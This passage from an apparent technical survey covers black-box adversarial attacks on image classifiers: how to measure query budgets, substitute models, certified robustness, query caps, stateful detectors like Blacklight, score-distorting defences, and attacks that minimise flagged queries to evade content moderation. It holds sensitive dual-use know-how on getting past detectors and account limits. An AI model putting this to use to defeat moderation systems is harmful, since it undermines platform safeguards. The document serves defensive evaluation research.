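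The tester can also use the table to find the budget for a given success rate. If successes are evenly spaced between the rows, A needs about 650 queries per photograph to fool the classifier on half the photographs, and B needs about 940. B needs about 1,800 to reach three quarters, and A never reaches that rate.

The medians are misleading because they cover different photographs. A's median covers the 60 photographs on which A succeeded, while B's also includes at least 35 on which A failed. If B's first 60 successes were on the same photographs as A's, B's median for those 60 would be about 600 instead of 900. Stopping an attack early can even improve its median. If A stopped after 200 queries, it would succeed on only 30 photographs, but its median would fall to just under 100.

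Charging failures the whole budget, as *STROKE* does, removes that reward. Let S(q) be the share of photographs on which the attack has succeeded within q queries. For a budget Q, the average number of queries is then

(1 − S(0)) + (1 − S(1)) + … + (1 − S(Q − 1)),

which is the area above the curve up to Q. For A and B the averages are about:

| Budget per photograph | Average for A | Average for B |
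|---|---|---|
| 900 | 550 | 706 |
| 2,000 | 1,011 | 1,084 |
| 10,000 | 4,211 | 1,790 |

This average also depends on the budget, and at 2,000 queries it still makes A look better, even though B has 20 more successes. An evaluation should report the success rate alongside the average, preferably at several budgets.

Dividing average queries by success rate does not solve the problem, because which attack looks better still depends on how failures are counted. Zheng and colleagues used this ratio to judge how well different classifiers resist attack. In the invented example, with a budget of 10,000 queries, the ratio is about 590 for A and 1,430 for B if the averages cover only successes. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, it is about 7,000 for A and 1,900 for B.

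The curve's starting point also shows how often an attack succeeds before it has received any answer from the classifier. In a test for their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of ImageNet photographs with its first query. A tester can plot random noise as another attack to see how many photographs need no real search.

Attacks that minimise the perturbation start with an image that is already misclassified, so the tester should record the shortest change found so far at each budget and count how many images have a change within the limit. This gives an ordinary budget-success curve. Rossi instead reports the average l2 length after 1,000 queries for images and after 500 for a medical dataset with 30 values per input. These averages allow a fair comparison at one budget, but they don't determine a success rate. An average of 3 could mean that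 all the changes have length 3, in which case none meets a limit of 2, or that half have length 1 and half have length 5, in which case half meet it.

### One-off and repeated costs

A curve of queries per photograph does not suit a substitute model, because the attacker makes the queries to train it only once. Suppose training takes 6,400 queries, as it did in the attack on MetaMind, and a direct search takes 2,000 per photograph. Direct searches would take 6,000 queries for three photographs and 8,000 for four, so the substitute is more efficient for four or more photographs, provided both methods succeed equally often.

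They often don't. If the substitute's adversarial examples fool the oracle on a share T of N photographs, each success costs 6,400/(TN) queries. If direct search succeeds on a share p, each of its successes costs 2,000/p. The two are equal when

N = 3.2 × p/T.

With p = 0.95 and T = 0.1, the substitute needs fewer queries per success from the 31st photograph onward. If training it takes 150,000 queries and T is still only 0.1, that point moves to the 713th photograph. Even these figures overstate the substitute's usefulness to an attacker who must alter particular photographs, since it fails on nine out of ten.

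An attacker can combine the methods by testing the substitute's example first, which takes one query, and searching directly only if it fails. For N photographs this takes

6,400 + N(1 + 2,000(1 − T))

queries, if the remaining photographs are no harder to search than the others. The combination beats direct search alone from the 7th photograph if T is one half, and from the 33rd if T is a tenth.

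An attacker who uses public models as surrogates spends no queries on training them. Suya and colleagues compared three score-based methods in this setting. ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose its search directions, needed 1,242 queries on average and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Square Attack without surrogates needed 2,317 and succeeded on all of them, so ODS-RGF looked nearly twice as efficient. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, first trying adversarial examples transferred from them and searching only when those failed. This version succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, which shows that ODS-RGF had looked more efficient only because Square Attack was tested without surrogates.

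The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues supports this result. The best label-only attack, CISA, and the best score-based attack, MCG, both use surrogates. A test that includes only attacks without surrogates may therefore greatly overestimate how many queries an attacker needs.

Some attackers care more about computing time than about the number of queries. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at small query budgets, but RayS succeeded far more often in the same computing time. An attacker who can query without limit, such as one with an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware, would probably choose RayS.

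### What successes and failures prove

Each success gives an upper bound on the number of queries the best possible attack needs. In the invented example, B fooled the classifier on 57 of the 100 photographs with at most 1,100 queries each, so the best possible attack needs no more than 1,100 queries for any of those 57. A better attack could lower this bound, but no later result can raise it unless the classifier or the terms of the test change.

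The tester could tighten the bound by running several attacks and recording, for each photograph, the fewest queries that any of them needed. But a real attacker does not know in advance which attack will work best. An attacker who alternates between two attacks can succeed within 2q queries on every photograph where either attack alone would succeed within q. With k attacks, the limit is kq queries.

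When one attack fails on a photograph, a better one may still succeed. Attack A failed on 40 photographs, but attack B failed on only five in total, so B must have succeeded on at least 35 of those 40. A single attack's success rate is also uncertain. If an attack fails on all 100 randomly chosen photographs, its success rate on other photographs could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes the same limitation in terms of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Calculating it exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers attack the classifier and report the share of inputs it still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more inputs.

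Djilani and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, show how much the choice of attack matters. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an ordinary classifier but only 2.17% against one with a defence from 2020. BASES, another attack, uses the oracle's answers to adjust the weight of each surrogate. Against the most robust models, it succeeded on 1.26% of images at first, and on 12.55% when given surrogates that had been trained to resist attack. Relying on the first result would have underestimated the risk about tenfold.

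Acharya and colleagues found an even larger difference when they printed and scanned their altered ballots. Examples from five query attacks never fooled one of the classifiers, a ResNet20, but examples made with a substitute model, under an l1 limit of 20, fooled it on 39.6% of images.

It is also hard to know when an attack has run long enough. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that many attacks had not finished after 100,000 queries, and most of those were still unfinished after 200,000 or 300,000. This was particularly common for one label-only attack and for attacks on MNIST. Extra queries had little effect in those cases, but extra local computation can make a large difference. MIDI-FGSM, a transfer attack, succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after 40 steps on the surrogates, and on nearly 80% after enough further steps. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running attacks until the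 success rate stops rising, although a plateau for one attack doesn't show what other attacks could achieve.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter a classifier's label for a given input. The proof does not depend on how the attacker searches, so it holds for any number of queries, even against an attacker with white-box access.

The simplest proof uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. S is negative while the label remains "cat". If S equals −m for the original photograph and can rise by at most L per unit of l2 length, no change shorter than m/L can make S positive. It is difficult to prove a small enough L for a deep network, and an L that is far too large makes m/L too short to be useful.

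Randomised smoothing avoids this calculation. The service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the photograph and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "cat", and suppose p is greater than one half. When an attacker shifts the photograph by a given distance, p falls fastest if the underlying classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, a shift of length r lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. This stays above one half as long as

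r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.23, about as far as a photograph on the image service moves when every pixel value shifts by one level. In practice, the developer estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies and must allow for sampling error, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong. Each certificate also requires running the classifier many times.

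Certificates limit how high the budget-success curve can rise. If the developer can certify the correct label for 30 of 100 photographs at the chosen perturbation limit, no attack can succeed on more than 70, whatever its budget. Attack results and certificates can also be checked against each other. Since B succeeded on 95 photographs, a valid method could certify at most the other five under the same terms.

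A certificate does not cover larger changes, or changes measured under a different norm unless the certified limit implies a limit under that norm. It also does not prevent extraction. For a linear classifier, the developer can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly, but an attacker who sees scores can still copy the whole classifier with about d + 1 queries.

### Whether practice has changed

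In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues objected that researchers often compared attacks with unequal knowledge and chose tests that were too easy. They asked researchers to test targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and classifiers trained to resist attack. In their transfer tests, nearly every attack approached 100% success in the easy setting. Halving the perturbation limit from 16 levels to 8 brought some below 60%, and against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

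Some recent papers report budgets more fully. *GreedyPixel* (2025) varied the query limit and found that it markedly affected success, especially for difficult images. *STROKE* gives success rates at 5,000 and 10,000 queries for targeted and untargeted attacks, and its supplement gives medians and query counts for successful attacks only. *GRAPE* (2026) reports the number of queries to the first success and the success rate at a fixed budget. It also explains why the whole curve of success rate against queries matters when time or the price of queries limits the attacker.

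Other recent papers still make comparisons that are hard to interpret. Acharya and colleagues attributed Square Attack's lead on the ballot classifiers to its use of scores, but it also had six times the budget of the other query attacks. Curves for all the attacks up to the smaller budget would have separated the two explanations. These papers are too few to show how common either practice is.

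## Limiting an attacker's queries

A service operator can cap queries, charge for them, refuse those that look like part of an attack, or return less information in each answer. How much these measures help depends on how many queries the attacker needs to reach their goal.

### Caps and prices

Suppose the image service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. An attacker with ten accounts can make 10,000 queries a day, or 300,000 in 30 days. Using the costs from earlier sections, that budget goes this far:

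| Goal | Queries needed, about | What 300,000 queries allow |
|---|---|---|
| One misclassified photograph, with scores | 300 | 1,000 photographs |
| One misclassified photograph, with labels | 500 to 3,000 | 100 to 600 photographs |
| A substitute that agrees on 70% to 85% of photographs | 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 to 30 substitutes |
| A copy of a two-class linear model, with scores | 3,073 | 97 copies |
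| A copy of a two-class linear model, with labels | up to 307,000 | almost one copy |
| The parameters of a small four-layer ReLU network, with labels | 5.3 billion | 0.006% of the attack |

The cap is effective only against the last attack, which would take the ten accounts about 1,450 years. Finishing it in 30 days would take about 177,000 accounts. If the service returns scores, an attacker with one account can get a single photograph misclassified in less than a day, using 300 queries. To make those queries last a month for an attacker with ten accounts, the operator would have to limit each account to one query a day.

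Few operators could set a cap that low, because it has to allow the heaviest legitimate customer's queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) reported that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, one account can make 300,000 queries in under three hours.

Prices limit queries in much the same way. Google charged $1.50 per thousand queries at the time, so 300 queries would have cost 45 cents and 300,000 would have cost $450. Of the attacks in the table, only the last would have cost millions.

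A cap can guarantee that an attacker won't be able to copy a network exactly with certainty. By the counting argument, 300,000 labels are far too few to identify a network with a million parameters, if every setting of the parameters is possible. The guarantee no longer holds if the service returns all ten scores in full, and it does not rule out a substitute that agrees with the service on most photographs.

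A query cap doesn't guarantee protection against adversarial examples. An attacker can make them on a public model without sending the service any queries, and such examples have fooled some recent models more than half the time. Only certified robustness rules out small adversarial changes regardless of what the attacker knows. An attacker who will accept any error doesn't need to alter an image because, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out, a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels about one ordinary photograph in 13.

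### Detecting near-identical queries

Most searches for an adversarial example send long runs of almost identical images. HopSkipJump sends a hundred or more slightly different versions of one image just to estimate which way the boundary faces. In tests on ImageNet, *Blacklight* found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Few ordinary customers send images this similar, so a service can look for runs of similar queries.

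A detector that stores information about earlier queries is called stateful. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual components: the classifier, a program that reduces each query to a compact summary, a store of past summaries, and a similarity threshold above which the service rejects the query or bans the account.

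Chen, Carlini and Wagner built what they believe was the first such detector for adversarial examples. For each account, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each new image into 256 numbers. Its training makes these numbers similar for images that look alike.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the operator closes the account.

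The detector's threshold was set so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer sent them all in random order. Two label-only attacks were then tested against it, each of which had to produce a chosen wrong label by changing pixel values by up to about 13 levels. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. An attack based on natural evolution strategies took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections.

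Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, which is the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attacks still succeeded every time, but only if the attacker opened a new account after each detection. The Boundary Attack needed 288 accounts to produce one altered image. Its queries would have cost about $22 at Google's price, so the accounts would be the main expense if each needed its own phone number or credit card. The researchers also designed attacks to avoid their own detector, and the best of the targeted ones still needed 97 accounts.

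#### Rejecting queries instead of closing accounts

*Blacklight* describes a detector of the same name that compares each query with those from all customers and rejects any that match. It therefore does not depend on accounts being expensive.

For a photograph on the image service, Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most small alterations. It then slides a window of 20 values across them, one value at a time, and computes a hash at each of the 3,053 positions. A hash is a number that is always the same for identical contents and looks random otherwise. Blacklight keeps 50 of these hashes, chosen by their numerical order, as the photograph's fingerprint. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so a small alteration usually leaves most of the fingerprint unchanged. If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of a stored photograph, the service rejects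 the query.

The researchers compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10, giving each attack 100,000 queries and as many accounts as it needed:

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| Natural evolution strategies, labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
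| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The 2019 detector clears its store after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, just under 2%. It did badly in this test because accounts were free. Blacklight first flagged most attacks after two to six queries, but it needed 28 on average for the Boundary Attack.

*MalProtect* (2023), a detector for attacks on malware classifiers, also pools the queries of all users because an attacker can open many accounts.

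#### Storage and false alarms

Storing records of past queries costs little. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the fingerprints of a million queries take up 1.6 gigabytes. The 2019 detector stores 512 bytes per query. A customer who used Google's full allowance for 100 hours would send 10.8 million images, and the detector's records of them would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner priced at 14 cents a month.

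Search time matters more. *Blacklight* reports that comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes, while checking a fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones took a few milliseconds. It suggests clearing the stored fingerprints every day or two. In its CIFAR-10 test, the fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker stopped at every rejection and waited for a daily reset.

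False alarms are the larger drawback, and their effect depends on how the operator responds. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated photographs should expect one false alarm. If the service only rejects the query, the customer loses one answer. If it closes the account at the first alarm, 63% of such customers lose their accounts. A stricter detector also raises more false alarms. Lowering Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 increased its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%.

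Even these rates are probably too low for many real services, because the test collections are mostly unrelated photographs. Customers resend pictures, upload several shots of the same scene, or share a popular image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical and could all trigger the alarm.

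*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such false alarms to comparing each new query with one stored query at a time, and argues that this also makes detectors easier to evade. Another approach, called boundary detection, uses the classifier's scores instead of the images. It flags accounts that send many inputs near the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* objects that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to a successful adversarial example.

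Attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated some of these systems, including Blacklight, so a detection rate measured against unmodified attacks is an optimistic estimate.

#### Attacks with little to detect

Detection also gets harder as attacks use fewer queries. *Blacklight* simulated such attacks by keeping only a small sample of the queries from real ones. With 50 queries per attack, Blacklight still detected at least 89% of attacks of every type. With ten, it detected all attacks of one type but only 31% of another. An attack that sends only the finished adversarial example gives Blacklight nothing to detect unless a similar image is already in the store.

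Copying attacks vary more in how easily they can be detected. Recovering a network's parameters takes millions of binary searches that change one pixel value at a time, so a detector should notice them quickly. The substitute training method of Papernot and colleagues also creates each new image by slightly altering an earlier one. But an attacker who trains a substitute on unrelated generated photographs sends queries that may look like an ordinary customer's.

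### Answers that reveal less

A service can also return less information with each answer, most simply by leaving out the scores. This makes parameter recovery much harder, since the label-only attack on LeNet-5 took about 13 times as many queries as the one that used raw outputs. Leaving out the scores does less to stop an attacker from finding a single adversarial example, because the best label-only attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

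Rounding the scores is a compromise. Suppose the service rounds to whole percentages, and a small alteration lowers the score for "cat" from 97.3% to 97.1%. The service returns 97% both times, so the attacker cannot tell that the alteration helped and has to make larger changes to see any effect.

Random noise also hides small differences, but an attacker can average it out by repeating queries. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent for each query, the average of m answers to the same query has a standard deviation of σ/√m. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many queries.

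However the operator changes the scores, an attacker can ignore them, so changing them never protects better than leaving them out.

#### Misleading scores

Two defences from 2026 change the scores systematically so that the attacker searches in the wrong direction. Both leave the label unchanged.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, start from the margin f, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. An attacker tries to reduce f by following its slope. The service returns altered probabilities, which give a different margin f̃. It chooses them to minimise

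⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩,

the inner product of the two slopes, so that f̃ points the attacker away from the changes that work. A limit on the total change to the probabilities is supposed to keep them useful.

The researchers compared this with older defences on CIFAR-10. Each attack had 1,000 queries per image:

| Defence | Square Attack, l-infinity | Square Attack, l2 | Bandits, l2 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
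| None | 99.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | none |
| Noise added to the image | 80.5% | 24.9% | 11.6% | 1% |
| Noise added to the scores | 64.1% | 21.0% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Random scaling of the scores | 47.3% | 12.8% | 4.2% | 0% |
| AAA, which makes the margin rise and fall in waves | 43.4% | 9.8% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Gradient confusion did best in all three tests, but it did not lead in every setting. On an ImageNet vision transformer under the l-infinity limit, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images defended by gradient confusion and 26.7% of those defended by AAA. AAA was weaker against attackers who adapted to it. The better of two adapted attacks succeeded on 40.5% of images against AAA, while neither exceeded 30.1% against gradient confusion.

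It is unclear why the method works so well. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading slope was on average only 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. An attacker who followed it in a straight line would still make about 89% as much progress per step as one following the true slope. An attacker trying small random steps would misjudge whether a step helped about 15% of the time (the angle divided by 180 degrees). Neither effect seems large enough to explain the sharp drop in attack success. Javeri and colleagues note that their measurements do not establish the cause.

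Gradient confusion gives ordinary users less reliable confidence values. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, slightly more than the intended limit of 0.5. That is equivalent to reporting 66% for a class whose real score is 95% and spreading the difference over other classes. AAA's average was 0.28. Gradient confusion also makes the classifier about 15% slower.

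*Dashed Line Defense* uses a simpler method that takes almost no extra computation. It works on the margin between the two highest raw scores and divides the possible margins into intervals of equal length, 6 in the main experiments. Within each interval there are many narrow bands. In every other band the reported margin falls when the true margin falls, and in the bands between them it rises. For six true margins, the published settings give:

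| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8.85 |
| 7.2 | 7.44 |
| 6.9 | 7.53 |
| 6.6 | 8.22 |
| 6.3 | 8.01 |
| 5.9 | 0.03 |

Suppose an attack keeps only changes that lower the reported margin. It accepts the step from 7.5 to 7.2 but then rejects images with true margins of 6.9, 6.6 and 6.3, even though each is closer to the boundary. It can advance only if a single step takes the true margin below 6.

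The researchers tested the defence against Square Attack on ImageNet, allowing 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per value. On a WideResNet-50, the attack's success rate fell from 98.4% to 27.7%. They also tried three versions of the attack adapted to such defences, and the best succeeded on 39.1% of images. On MaxViT-T, a more robust network, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 9.0%, or to 18.6% with the best adapted version.

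The last row of the table shows how this can affect an ordinary user. In a two-class service, a margin of 5.9 means 99.7% confidence, but the user would see 50.7%. A user who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would send this one too.

*Dashed Line Defense* notes that its method has no effect on label-only attacks, and the same is true of gradient confusion. Wang and colleagues' label-only attacks, which succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet photographs, would work just as well against either defence. A service that returned only labels would be at least as well protected, without misleading anyone. Distorting scores therefore makes sense only for services whose customers need scores, but it harms those customers.

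### When some queries cost more than others

On some services, an attacker can be penalised for queries that the classifier flags. Suppose someone wants to upload an explicit picture to a social network that automatically detects such pictures. Each version the detector recognises counts as a violation, while a version that gets through has no consequences. The number of flagged queries may then matter much more than the total number.

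Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write the cost of an attack as

total cost = c* × (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries),

where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. They take X, formerly Twitter, as an example. An account there could make 2,400 posts a day, but X would suspend it after roughly five to ten violations. If the limit is ten, a flagged post uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one uses up 1/2,400 of an account's daily allowance. If the attacker opens a new account whenever either limit is reached, c* is 240.

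Ordinary label-only attacks do badly under these rules because they work close to the boundary, where about half of their queries fall on the flagged side. A binary search of twenty queries produces about ten violations, which is enough to lose the account. An attack with 1,000 queries would use up about 50 accounts, whereas it would need only one if the daily limit were the only rule.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr drew attention to this problem in 2023. According to Salmani and colleagues, the three researchers found that at least half the queries in existing attacks were flagged, and replaced binary search with a method based on a puzzle about dropping eggs. The puzzle is to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using only a few eggs. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start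 from an image that the detector allows and move towards the forbidden one in small steps until a query is flagged. This produces only one flagged query, but if there are a million positions, it can take up to a million queries.

Reducing violations in this way can take a very large number of unflagged queries. Salmani and colleagues report that the version of HopSkipJump designed to avoid flags made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts, and the million unflagged ones would use up about 400.

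Their own framework accounts for both costs. Its search tests points closer to the allowed image when c* is large, and becomes an ordinary binary search when c* is 1. When c* was 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this search. The framework also estimates the boundary's direction from points slightly farther inside the allowed region, so that fewer of these queries are flagged.

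The researchers tested the framework on ImageNet classifiers, treating the photograph's original label as the flagged answer. With c* at 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, an ordinary attack can afford only about 500 queries, half of them flagged. The table gives the median l2 length of the changes on two networks:

| Attack | Ordinary version | Version adapted to unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 23.7 and 22.5 | 12.3 and 10.7 |
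| CGBA | 10.0 and 9.7 | 6.2 and 5.6 |

When flagged queries carried only two to five times the weight of others, the gains were small. With c* at 10,000 or more, the adapted attacks also beat the earlier version of HopSkipJump designed to avoid flags, even when the researchers counted only flagged queries.

For a defender, these results mean that a count of total queries overstates the threat from ordinary attacks on a service that closes accounts quickly, but a published count of flagged queries may leave out a million unflagged ones.

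The operator can raise c* by closing accounts after fewer violations, but then more innocent users lose their accounts. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary posts and an innocent user makes 1,000 posts. If the service closes accounts at the first violation, the user has a 63% chance of losing the account. If it waits for the tenth violation, the chance falls to about one in nine million, but an attacker can make ten times as many flagged queries from each account.
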